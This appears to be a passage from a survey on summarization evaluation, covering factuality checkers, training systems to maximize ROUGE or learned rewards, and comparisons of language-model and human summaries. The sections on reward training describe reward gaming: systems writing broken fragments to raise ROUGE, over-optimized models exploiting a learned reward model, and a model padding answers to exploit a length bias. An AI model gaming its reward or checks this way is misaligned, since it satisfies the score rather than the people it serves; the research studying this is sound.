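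Maynez and colleagues also used the checker to choose the best of the four systems' summaries for each article. The share of faithful summaries rose to 31.5%, from 26.9% for BertS2S alone, while ROUGE-1 fell from 0.384 to 0.359. A system could easily exploit such a checker by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always implies, so they recommend using it with a reference-based metric such as ROUGE.

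A question-answering checker generates questions from the summary, answers them from the article and compares those answers with the summary's. If a summary names the wrong winner of a match, the question "Who won?" should get two different answers. But the questions can miss the error. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, one system wrote that a coal mine in South Yorkshire had collapsed as a result of the loss of a coal mine. The checker generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer was "coal" in both the summary and the article. The checker's scores correlated only weakly with faithfulness, at 0.04.

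The early checkers were especially weak on XSum. In FRANK, the entailment checker FactCC had a partial Pearson correlation with human judgments of 0.36 on CNN/DailyMail but only 0.07 on XSum, below ROUGE-1's 0.15. By Spearman's coefficient, FactCC correlated better than ROUGE-1 on XSum, 0.25 to 0.09, so which of the two did better there depends on the statistic. FactCC was trained on CNN/DailyMail texts with artificial errors, such as swapped pronouns, which may not teach it to detect the invented details typical of XSum.

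Later checkers give a yes-or-no verdict, and researchers count how often it matches the human label. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the faithful texts and one for finding the hallucinated ones. The paper's checker, also called FaithLens, is a language model with 8 billion parameters that explains its verdicts. The table compares it with other specialized checkers and with general language models prompted with the article and the claim.

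| Checker | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (specialized) | 70.0 | 72.7 |
| ClearCheck (specialized) | 72.8 | 78.6 |
| FaithLens (specialized) | 84.9 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o | 62.3 | 74.9 |
| o3-mini | 64.4 | 81.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 86.8 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 | 72.7 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the newest models were far better than GPT-4o. On XSum they showed no such improvement, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than GPT-4o. Cost is now less of an obstacle, since checking 1,200 samples cost $15.30 with GPT-5.2 and about $0.10 with FaithLens.

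Scores vary between studies. ClearCheck scored 87.2 on CNN/DailyMail in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced it, over 14 points more than in the table. *HalluGuard* (2025) uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Random guessing gives 50%. The open model Qwen3-32B reached 69.1% on CNN/DailyMail and 76.3% on XSum.

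Checkers may also rely on superficial cues. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) trained a simple model to predict human labels from surface features. Every checker did best on the summaries that this model got right, and even the newer ones struggled on the hardest cases. *Thomson* (2026), which tests a language model on 1,250 XSum summaries with labels from Maynez and colleagues, notes that one such cue, overlap with the article, is less informative on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail.

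The human labels also contain errors. According to Si and colleagues, an earlier review of the two benchmarks they use found that 9.1% of the examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label, so they tested on a cleaned version. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found a more systematic error in summaries of several sentences, where annotators often accept a summary with one false sentence if the rest is correct, although it should count as unfaithful. They had five open language models check such summaries sentence by sentence. The best model, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with a careful human check on only 10% to 14% of the sentences. But when one false sentence was enough to fail a summary, its verdicts on whole summaries had correlations of only 0.19 to 0.40 with the benchmark labels.

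In one of the four benchmarks, which excludes CNN/DailyMail, 40% of the summaries labeled "faithful" contained a sentence that all five models rejected. An annotator reviewed 28 of these sentences and confirmed that 22 were unfaithful. A checker loses points for correctly rejecting such a summary.

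## Training systems to maximize ROUGE

Researchers also train summarization systems to maximize ROUGE, the same score they use to evaluate them. In studies from 2017 and 2019, this raised ROUGE scores by about three to four points but made the summaries much harder to read. Rewards learned from human judgments worked better, though they also failed when systems were trained too heavily to maximize them.

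### How a metric becomes a reward

An abstractive system writes one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the article and the words it has already written. The usual training method, maximum likelihood, adjusts the system so that the reference summary becomes more probable. If the reference consists of the words y₁ to yₙ, the loss to be minimized is

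L_ML = −Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, article)

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) give two reasons why maximum-likelihood training doesn't lead to the best ROUGE scores. During training, the system always continues from the correct words of the reference summary, but in use it continues from its own words, so its errors accumulate. The training also treats a single wording as correct, although many other summaries would be acceptable.

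ROUGE can't simply replace this loss. Training makes many small changes to the system's probabilities, and a small change usually leaves the finished summary, and therefore its ROUGE score, exactly as it was. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by treating the score as a reward for a whole summary. In the version Paulus and colleagues used, the system writes two summaries of each article. For one, s, it draws each word at random according to its probabilities, and for the other, g, it always takes the most probable word. If r is the ROUGE score, the loss is

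L_RL = (r(g) − r(s)) · log p(s | article)

If s scores 0.45 and g scores 0.40, the first factor is −0.05, and training reduces the loss by making s more probable. Training makes s less probable if it scores lower than g, and in both cases the reason for the difference in scores has no effect.

A weak measure does more harm as a training objective than in a table of results. When researchers use ROUGE only to report results, the system has written its summaries without regard to the score. Among such summaries, ROUGE correlates with fluency, although it doesn't measure it. A system trained to maximize ROUGE can break that correlation by writing less grammatical sentences that match more of the reference summary. Random errors in the metric largely cancel out over the 287,113 training articles of CNN/DailyMail, but a consistent error, such as giving full credit for words in a broken sentence,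 keeps pushing the system in the same direction.

### Higher scores and broken sentences

Paulus and colleagues trained three versions of the same neural system, one with likelihood alone, one with ROUGE-L F1 as the reward, and one with a mixture of the two. Crowd workers then rated summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 1 to 10 for readability and informativeness ("relevance" in the paper). Five workers rated each summary without knowing which version had produced it.

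| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.383 | 0.148 | 0.355 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 0.412 | 0.158 | 0.391 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 0.399 | 0.158 | 0.369 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The ROUGE-trained system scored 2.9 ROUGE-1 points higher than the likelihood-trained system, but the crowd workers rated it lower on both qualities. In SummEval, the three pretrained models led in ROUGE by about as much, and the experts also favored them. Such a lead is much weaker evidence of better summaries when one of the systems was trained to maximize ROUGE.

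For one article, about a Formula 1 race in Bahrain, the ROUGE-trained system's summary begins with a normal sentence and ends in fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." Its ROUGE-1 is 0.50, compared with 0.42 for the likelihood-trained system's summary. Paulus and colleagues found that short, cut-off sentences near the end were the most common fault.

Such fragments can raise a summary's F1 score. At a score of 0.40, adding a stray "in" or "the" raises the expected score if the word has more than a 20% chance of matching, and its chance is often higher than that.

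The full stops may also raise the score, since Lin's ROUGE-L compares the texts sentence by sentence. The candidate "the gunman killed police" scored 0.50 against "police killed the gunman". Split into "The gunman. Killed. Police." it scores 1.00, because each fragment is matched separately and their order doesn't count. If the reward worked this way, a system could avoid the penalty for wrong word order by writing in fragments. ROUGE-2 was no better as a reward. When Paulus and colleagues tried it, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

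The mixture minimizes γ · L_RL + (1 − γ) · L_ML, with γ = 0.9984. The likelihood term keeps the system close to normal English, since a string of fragments is an unlikely continuation of good text. Because γ also corrects for the different sizes of the two terms, the likelihood term's weight of 0.0016 doesn't measure how much it contributes. The mixture kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and had the highest human ratings, although its lead over likelihood training was only about 0.3 points on each quality.

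Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, repeated the experiment with a different system, a small version of Bottom-Up. They also tried rewards that combined ROUGE-L with two question-answering scores. To compute these scores, a program generates questions from the article, and a question-answering model answers them from the summary. One score measures how well the model's answers match the correct ones, and the other is the probability it assigns to the correct answers. Three English speakers rated the summaries of 50 articles.

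| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood only) | 0.422 | 0.178 | 0.374 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.456 | 0.163 | 0.416 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and questions, equal weights | 0.434 | 0.181 | 0.383 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| ROUGE-L and questions, learned weights | 0.427 | 0.178 | 0.379 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

When ROUGE-L was the only reward, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose by three to four points, while ROUGE-2, both question-answering scores and both human ratings fell. Readability fell furthest, from 7.07 to 2.14. Scialom and colleagues report that these summaries often started reasonably and then became meaningless. Yet the summaries' ROUGE-1 of 0.456 is higher than the published scores of BART, Pegasus and MatchSum, all about 0.44. The drop in ROUGE-2 could have been a warning sign, but ROUGE-2 rose along with the other scores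 in the experiment by Paulus and colleagues.

Informativeness fell much less than readability in both studies, which fits the earlier evidence that ROUGE measures content better than writing quality. The bad writing may have caused some of the fall in informativeness, since it is hard to learn from an unreadable summary. In the ratings that Paulus and colleagues collected, the two qualities had a Spearman correlation of 0.77 with each other, while ROUGE-L correlated at only 0.13 with readability and 0.18 with informativeness.

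The better results with question answering come only partly from the reward. Scialom and colleagues set γ to 0.5 for these runs, which gives the likelihood term far more weight than the 0.0016 it had in the earlier mixture. They describe the ROUGE run only as consistent with Paulus and colleagues, so it probably had less protection against bad English. Comparing the two question-answering rewards is fairer because both used γ = 0.5. The one that gave ROUGE-L a larger share had a readability score of 5.94, against 6.96 for the other.

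### Systems that can only pick sentences

Training a system to maximize ROUGE doesn't always make its summaries worse. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning*, used the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L F1 as the reward to train a system called Refresh. In two human evaluations, participants found its summaries more informative and complete than those of the systems it was compared with. Refresh selects whole sentences from the news article, so it can't raise its score by writing fragments.

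The ROUGE reward also solved a problem with likelihood training for systems that select sentences from an article. Likelihood training needs a label for every sentence, and researchers usually mark the one set of sentences that scores best against the reference. In a CNN article about a mosquito-borne virus, the best set had an average ROUGE of 59.3 out of 100, but 15 other sets scored above 50. Likelihood training treats those 15 sets as wrong, while a ROUGE reward gives each of them credit.

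An extractive system can still raise its ROUGE score by choosing long sentences or selecting nearly the same content twice, and readers notice both.

### A reward learned from 2,500 ratings

Reinforcement learning scores one summary at a time, so it depends on ROUGE's summary-level correlation with human judgments, which is where ROUGE is weakest. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) measured this correlation on 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/DailyMail articles. Each article had its reference summary and four summaries by neural systems from 2017, including the likelihood and mixture versions of Paulus and colleagues' model. Five crowd workers had rated each summary's overall quality on a three-point scale from −1 to 1.

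Böhm and colleagues also measured each metric's precision and recall in identifying good summaries. They called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it was among the top two of the five for its article. Precision is the share of a metric's picks that were good, and recall is the share of good summaries that it picked.

| Metric | Spearman | Pearson | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
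| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 39% | 43% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 41% | 44% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.27 | 0.30 | 39% | 43% |
| Learned reward | 0.51 | 0.53 | 56% | 61% |

More than half of the summaries with good ROUGE scores were not good summaries. A fifth of the 2,500 summaries are the references, which score perfectly because they are compared with themselves, so the correlations could differ for machine summaries alone.

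The learned reward in the last row is a small neural network on top of BERT, a pretrained language model. It takes the article and the summary as input, without a reference, and learns from pairs of summaries to score the better-rated one higher. Böhm and colleagues tested it on articles it had not trained on, but the test summaries came from the same four systems and the same pool of ratings as its training data, which gave it an advantage over ROUGE.

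They then trained summarization systems with the learned reward. The cleanest test used ExtAbsRL, which selects sentences with reinforcement learning and then rewrites them with a separate component, because the new reward changed only the selection. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. Replacing the original ROUGE reward with the learned one raised the average rating from 1.75 to 2.20 but lowered ROUGE-1 from 0.409 to 0.392. Less repetition was one reason for the higher ratings. Six of the 20 summaries contained redundant sentences under the ROUGE reward, compared with two under the learned reward. The learned reward could not prevent errors in the rewriting. In one article, the boxer Pacquiao promised to be on time, but the summary attributed the promise to his opponent, Mayweather.

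In a second test, five people rated purely extractive summaries of 30 articles, and their ranking was the reverse of the ROUGE-1 ranking.

| System | Reward | ROUGE-1 | Human rating (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExtAbsRL, selection only | ROUGE | 0.415 | 1.66 |
| Refresh | ROUGE | 0.400 | 2.27 |
| NeuralTD | learned | 0.396 | 2.52 |

ExtAbsRL wrote the longest summaries, averaging about 95 words and punctuation marks against 83 to 86 for the other two, which probably raised its ROUGE score. Böhm and colleagues gave NeuralTD a bonus for each of the article's first three sentences that it selected. SummEval's experts had rated those same sentences very highly, so some of NeuralTD's lead may come from the bonus.

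### A reward learned from comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, extended the approach to much larger models at OpenAI. They used Reddit posts whose writers had also written short summaries. Labelers from a freelancing platform and two labeling companies read a post and chose the better of two summaries, 64,832 times in all. The researchers trained the labelers closely and checked their work. On a sample, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

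The reward model is a language model that reads a post and a summary and returns one number, r. For each comparison, its loss is

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns the difference between the two numbers into a probability that the labeler preferred the first summary. If the model rates the preferred summary 2 points higher than the other, the probability assigned to the labeler's choice is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13; if it rates that summary 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference, so the labelers don't have to agree on what a score of 5 means.

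Stiennon and colleagues tested the metrics on pairs of summaries by the same model, counting how often each metric scored the labeler's choice higher. Guessing would match the labeler 50% of the time.

| Summaries written by | ROUGE | Length | Reward model | Another labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, 1.3 billion parameters | 57.7% | 54.4% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| Supervised model, 6.7 billion | 56.9% | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
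| Model trained on human feedback, 6.7 billion | 49.9% | 55.8% | 62.3% | 60.4% |
| Supervised model on CNN/DailyMail, 6.7 billion | 55.2% | 62.4% | 66.5% | 66.9% |

The supervised models were trained to maximize the likelihood of human-written summaries. On their Reddit summaries, ROUGE matched labelers' preferences about 57% of the time, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.14. On summaries from the model trained on human feedback, ROUGE did no better than chance. Labelers also agreed less with each other on those summaries, so the pairs were harder to tell apart, but the reward model still did better than chance. On news articles, choosing the longer summary matched labelers' preferences more often than ROUGE did.

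The reward model could also detect when the roles of the people in a summary had been swapped, which ROUGE-1 misses completely. It scored the original higher than the researchers' altered version 97% of the time.

### Picking the best of N

Stiennon and colleagues ran the most direct test of ROUGE as a target, without using reinforcement learning. They had the supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters write N different summaries of a post, then kept the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or one of three reward models. They tried values of N up to 2,048 and had labelers compare the selected summaries with the human-written references. A larger N means stronger optimization of the score used for selection.

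When summaries were selected by ROUGE, the share that labelers preferred to the reference peaked at a smaller N and a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models. Beyond the peak, it fell much faster.

The decline is stronger evidence against ROUGE than the low peak. If summaries with higher ROUGE scores were always even slightly better on average, choosing from more candidates would bring small gains and never a decline. The decline means that, among the highest-scoring candidates, higher ROUGE goes with lower quality. The training method may have caused the fragments in the earlier studies, but here ROUGE was used only to choose among candidates from the same model.

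The learned reward had the same weakness further out. For the full method, Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to maximize

R = r − β · log(p_new / p_old)

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the trained model and the original supervised model assign to the summary. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original. With β = 0.05, a summary that has become ten times more probable loses 0.05 × 2.3, or about 0.12.

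The researchers weakened this penalty while optimizing against an earlier version of the reward model, to test the effect of stronger optimization. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, while the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. One of the over-optimized summaries, of a post about a broken fridge, begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Summaries of unrelated posts use nearly the same phrases. The over-optimized summaries still convey roughly what each post is about, but no labeler would choose them.

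That model had drifted very far from the original. Its divergence, the average of the logarithm in the penalty, was about 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the two models used for the main results. The method worked well at those moderate levels. Labelers preferred the smaller feedback-trained model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Part of the advantage came from length, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries and the reward model favored longer ones. Correcting for length lowered the preference rate for the larger feedback-trained model by about five points, to 65%.

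Learned signals still fail in this way. *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a small model that learned from a larger model's scores. The small model sometimes produced repeated phrases or hallucinations that the larger model scored highly. To reduce these errors, the researchers added a final round of training on preferences from GPT-4.1.

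### ROUGE rewards in 2025 and 2026

Human feedback is expensive. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelers' time, whereas a ROUGE reward needs only the references that a dataset already has. Some researchers still use ROUGE rewards, especially for extractive systems. *LexLattice* (Rittikar and Ramanna, 2026) trains a system to select paragraphs from European Union laws, using the average of three ROUGE F1 scores as the reward. The system adds paragraphs only up to the length of the reference, so it can't raise its score by selecting more text, and it can't produce broken sentences because it copies whole paragraphs. Training with this reward barely changed the scores. On English laws, ROUGE-1 rose from 0.548 to 0.550, and ROUGE-2 fell by less than 0.001, to 0.246. One likely reason is that the system had already trained on paragraphs chosen for their ROUGE scores.

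Other recent work uses different rewards. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) combines a score for matching topics with one for length. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) needs no references for training and uses ROUGE only to evaluate the results. On XSum, the method raised the ROUGE-L of a Llama model from 0.361 to 0.419. *HAEPO* (2025) rewards Reddit summaries for an F1 score, similarity in meaning and closeness in length, and includes human ratings. But the ratings compare training algorithms, two of which share the same reward, so they can't show whether the reward was good.

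*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares rewards directly using human ratings, though for long answers to questions and instructions instead of summaries. The team trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with each of four rewards: ROUGE-L, BERTScore, a large general reward model, and PrefBERT, a small model they had trained on human quality ratings. Four of the paper's authors rated answers to 150 prompts from 1 to 5, without seeing which model had written them.

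| Reward | Human rating | Rated 4 or 5 | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.21 | 38% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.31 | 42% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.23 | 41% | 180 |
| General reward model | 2.55 | 32% | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.36 | 51% | 258 |

Training on ROUGE-L did little good and, by these ratings, no great harm. The reward rose by only 0.05 during training, so the model probably changed too little for its output to deteriorate as that of the 2017 and 2019 systems had. It did become more repetitive, with the share of repeated word pairs rising from 4.7% to 8.6%. PrefBERT's advantage is hard to measure because at least one of its printed ratings must be wrong. Its overall rating is 3.36, but its ratings on the three datasets that make up the total range from 3.5 to 3.6.

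Training on the general reward model gave the worst result. The system learned that longer answers scored higher, and by step 60 its answers were reaching the 1,024-token limit. Of the four trained models, this one received the highest average score from GPT-4 as a judge and the lowest from the human raters.

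## Language-model summaries that readers preferred and ROUGE marked down

By 2022, a general language model could summarize an article from a one-sentence instruction, called a prompt. The leading specialized systems were fine-tuned, meaning that researchers had further trained a pretrained model on a dataset's articles and references. Readers who compared summaries from both preferred the prompted model's, although its ROUGE scores were much lower.

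### GPT-3 against two fine-tuned systems

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three systems. One was a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. BRIO had the best published results on both CNN/DailyMail and XSum, with a separate version fine-tuned for each. T0 takes prompts, as GPT-3 does, but its developers had fine-tuned it on many tasks, including summarizing articles from these two datasets.

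GPT-3's training data might have included older articles and their summaries, so the researchers collected 100 new articles each from CNN and the BBC, published between March and June 2022. They hired 60 crowd workers in the US for the CNN articles and 60 in the UK for the BBC articles. Three workers read each article with all three summaries and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed. The researchers asked them which summary they would like to see while browsing, without defining quality.

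The table shows how often a majority of the three workers picked each system. The ROUGE-L scores come from 500 older test articles per dataset.

| System | Best, CNN | Worst, CNN | ROUGE-L, CNN | Best, BBC | Worst, BBC | ROUGE-L, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 0.247 | 57% | 15% | 0.206 |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 0.314 | 20% | 56% | 0.410 |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 0.285 | 30% | 29% | 0.358 |

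For the BBC, the ROUGE-L ranking exactly reverses the workers' ranking. For CNN, ROUGE-L agrees with the workers on only one of the three pairs, BRIO over T0. The paper's introduction gives GPT-3's average deficit as 7 ROUGE-L points, but the detailed results vary widely. GPT-3 scored 6.7 points below BRIO on CNN articles, 11.1 on Daily Mail articles and 20.4 on XSum. Among the SummEval systems, a five-point lead was strong evidence of a better system, but here systems with much larger leads produced summaries that the workers liked less.

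The workers clearly preferred GPT-3 on average, but not for every article. Fewer than 30% of the articles had all three workers choosing GPT-3 as best, and more than 60% of the CNN articles had at least one choosing BRIO.

The BBC comparison is also less fair to BRIO than it looks. BRIO was trained on XSum articles, which lack their opening sentence. Given complete articles, it produced useless output about 30% of the time, such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". The researchers replaced these outputs with lower-ranked candidates where they could. Otherwise they removed the opening sentence and ran BRIO again, which often led to false statements. The CNN result is better evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

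### Why the fine-tuned systems score higher

Fine-tuning raises the probability a system assigns to a dataset's reference summaries, so the system learns their length, choice of details and phrasing. GPT-3's prompt specified only the number of sentences, three for CNN and one for the BBC. Its CNN summaries averaged 2.9 sentences of 23 words each, while BRIO's averaged 3.7 sentences of 16 words each. BRIO's also contained more names, dates and percentages, as CNN's references do.

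BRIO's summary of one CNN article about mortgage rates opens with words copied from the article, giving the average rate for a 30-year mortgage as "5.09% in the week ending June 2". GPT-3's summary opens with "Mortgage rates have fallen slightly in the past few weeks". It gives no figures, but it explains that many buyers can't afford a home and that the Federal Reserve is raising interest rates to control inflation. BRIO's summary doesn't mention the Federal Reserve.

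Suppose the reference consisted of "Mortgage rates fell slightly this week" and the 12-word sentence that BRIO copied, 18 words in all. (This reference is invented, but CNN's highlights often repeat details from the start of the article.) BRIO's summary has 48 words, counting hyphenated words as one, and 15 of them match, so its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 15/(18 + 48) = 0.45. GPT-3's summary has 51 words and 7 of them match, so it scores 2 × 7/(18 + 51) = 0.20. Both summaries report that rates had fallen, but GPT-3's "have fallen" does not match "fell", and its explanation of the causes only adds unmatched words. A reference that mentioned the Federal Reserve would narrow the gap.

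Length explains only a small part of the difference. On XSum, where references average 23 words, GPT-3 had a ROUGE-1 of 0.288 and BRIO 0.497. If their summaries were as long as the ones they wrote for the BBC articles, about 28 and 20 words, GPT-3 matched roughly seven words per summary and BRIO eleven. With the same seven matches in a 20-word summary, GPT-3 would still have scored only about 0.34. BRIO had probably also learned to guess the details in XSum references that the articles don't support, and some of those guesses match.

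The results on a fourth dataset, Newsroom, support this explanation. Newsroom was the only one of the four that T0 had not trained on, and the only one where GPT-3 had a higher ROUGE-L than T0 (0.222 to 0.214).

*ChatGPT vs Human-authored Text* (Liu and Demberg, 2023) provides more direct evidence because it compares a model with itself. ChatGPT summarized scientific papers for experts and for laypeople. Its ROUGE-1 was 0.255 with only a prompt and 0.479 after it had learned from sample summaries in the dataset, nearly the same as the 0.487 of an earlier fine-tuned system. The samples may have improved the summaries too, but they are unlikely to have made the summaries almost twice as good, so much of the gain probably came from learning what the references look like.

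### Better references from freelance writers

Imitating the references would do less harm if they were good summaries. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers rate the references alongside summaries from ten language models and from BRIO and Pegasus, using 100 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Three workers rated each summary, marking it as faithful or not and scoring its coherence and relevance, as Fabbri and colleagues define them, from 1 to 5.

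Training to follow instructions mattered more than size. Given only a prompt, a 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model trained this way scored 4.02 for coherence on CNN/DailyMail. The original GPT-3, which was 500 times as large but did not have this training, scored 2.65.

The table shows Instruct Davinci (the largest instruction-trained GPT-3), the two fine-tuned systems and the references. The last column gives the system-level Kendall's tau between ROUGE-L and each set of ratings, over all the systems tested.

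| Quality and dataset | Instruct Davinci | BRIO | Pegasus | Reference | Tau of ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, CNN/DailyMail | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Coherence, CNN/DailyMail | 4.15 | 3.94 | 3.93 | 3.20 | 0.48 |
| Relevance, CNN/DailyMail | 4.60 | 4.40 | 4.38 | 3.94 | 0.72 |
| Faithfulness, XSum | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.37 | −0.27 |
| Coherence, XSum | 4.41 | 4.68 | 4.73 | 4.13 | 0.71 |
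| Relevance, XSum | 4.28 | 3.89 | 3.85 | 3.00 | 0.30 |

The reference summaries have the lowest rating in every row. Zhang and colleagues also found that adding five XSum articles and their reference summaries to Instruct Davinci's prompt as examples lowered its faithfulness from 0.97 to 0.77.

ROUGE-L correlated best with the workers' ratings on the qualities where the references were good. Its two highest correlations were 0.72 for relevance on CNN/DailyMail and 0.71 for coherence on XSum, and the references were rated about 4 on both. For faithfulness on XSum, where most references failed, the correlation was negative. A summary that resembles an unfaithful reference is likely to be unfaithful too. The pattern is consistent, but six correlations are too few to establish a rule.

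To get better references, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers with experience in blog posts and marketing texts. For each of 100 articles, 50 from each dataset, three of the writers each wrote a summary of about 50 words. They spent 12 to 15 minutes on each summary and earned $4 for it. Crowd workers rated a sample of the new summaries 0.93 for faithfulness, 4.39 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance. These scores were much better than those of the old references and close to those of Instruct Davinci.

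The researchers then rescored the systems on XSum with the writers' summaries as references. Only the references had changed, and the correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness went from negative to clearly positive. The researchers describe this as an initial study, and it covers only one quality on one dataset, but it is good evidence that poor references had caused much of the disagreement.

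The new summaries also allowed a fairer comparison between people and the model. Six annotators, one of whom had also written summaries for the study, compared 100 pairs without knowing which summary was the model's. Both kinds averaged just over 50 words. The annotators preferred them equally often overall, but their tastes differed. Some consistently favored the writers and others the model, and agreement was very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07. The annotator who had also written summaries paraphrased heavily in them, but preferred the model's more literal ones 57% of the time.

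### Human summaries that beat five newer models

In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five tasks: summarizing single news articles, sets of news articles, dialogues and computer code, and writing summaries in a different language from the source. For each task, two graduate students compared pairs of summaries of 50 items for overall quality. On all five tasks, they preferred the language models' summaries to both the human references and the fine-tuned systems' summaries. Other annotators counted sentences with hallucinations and, for the sets of news articles, found 62 in the references and five in GPT-4's summaries. Pu and colleagues concluded that summarization was nearly solved and that most conventional work on new systems was no longer needed, and they recommended giving up ROUGE.

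*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* reaches a different conclusion with newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Kimi-K2.5. The material was also much more varied, including Chinese web novels, research papers summarized as news for general readers, sets of news articles on one event, videos of scientific talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages.

To qualify, crowd workers rated 20 sample texts that a specialist with a doctorate had already rated, and their scores had to correlate with the specialist's at 0.65 or more on each of four qualities. Of 787 candidates, 167 passed. Three qualified workers judged each of 1,820 items, which contained one human reference and five model summaries in random order. They rated the four qualities from 1 to 5 and ranked the six summaries overall, without knowing that a human had written one of them.

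The workers ranked the human reference higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the dataset. The references scored higher than every model on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on the five-point scale, but GPT and Claude scored higher than the references on coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points.

The models might have seen the published references during training, so the researchers also collected 120 new summaries, 24 per dataset. They hired 81 crowd workers, allowed up to two hours for each summary and banned AI tools. The human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five datasets. For the research papers, the lead in informativeness rose from 0.34 to 0.43 points. The result for the novels is surprising, because some are more than 100,000 characters long, which few people could read in two hours.

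Changing the prompts didn't reverse the result either. The researchers asked the models to list the main claims before summarizing, or to check and revise a draft. On average, the human summaries still won at least 64% of comparisons on informativeness and on faithfulness.

### Checking added facts against outside knowledge

A reference can contain a true statement that the source doesn't mention. For example, a journalist writing about a genetics paper may explain what a gene does, which the paper leaves out because its intended readers already know. Pu and colleagues counted any such statement as a hallucination, and these made up 73% of the hallucinations they found in references for sets of news articles. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* argues that checking only against the source is unfair to human writers, who more often add background on purpose, while models more often invent it.

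The researchers tested this with four automatic checkers that split a summary into single claims and look for evidence for each one. When the checkers could use both the source and web pages, the human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than the models'. When they could use only the source, the human summaries led by 0.063 to 0.065 on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, which consisted of research papers, the human summaries scored 0.689 and the models' scored between 0.724 and 0.752. The human score recovered when the checkers could use web pages again.

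The argument therefore holds for popular science, where a summary is expected to explain unfamiliar terms. It matters much less on the other four datasets, where people led under either rule. Nobody checked the additions Pu and colleagues found against outside sources, so we don't know whether they were true. Maynez and colleagues had earlier found that few machine-written additions were true, which fits the claim about models. But even a true addition can be a fault if the reader asked for a summary of the document alone.

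The models' errors were often easy to miss. As a demonstration, the researchers had all five models write an abstract of their own paper. Claude wrote that the study used eight linguistic metrics, when it used seven, and named the wrong measure of agreement. GPT wrote that Claude had come closest to the human references, when GPT itself had. A reader who hadn't studied the paper probably wouldn't notice any of these errors.

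### Why the studies disagree

Progress in language models can't explain the disagreement, because the newer models are much stronger than GPT-3 and should have done better against people.

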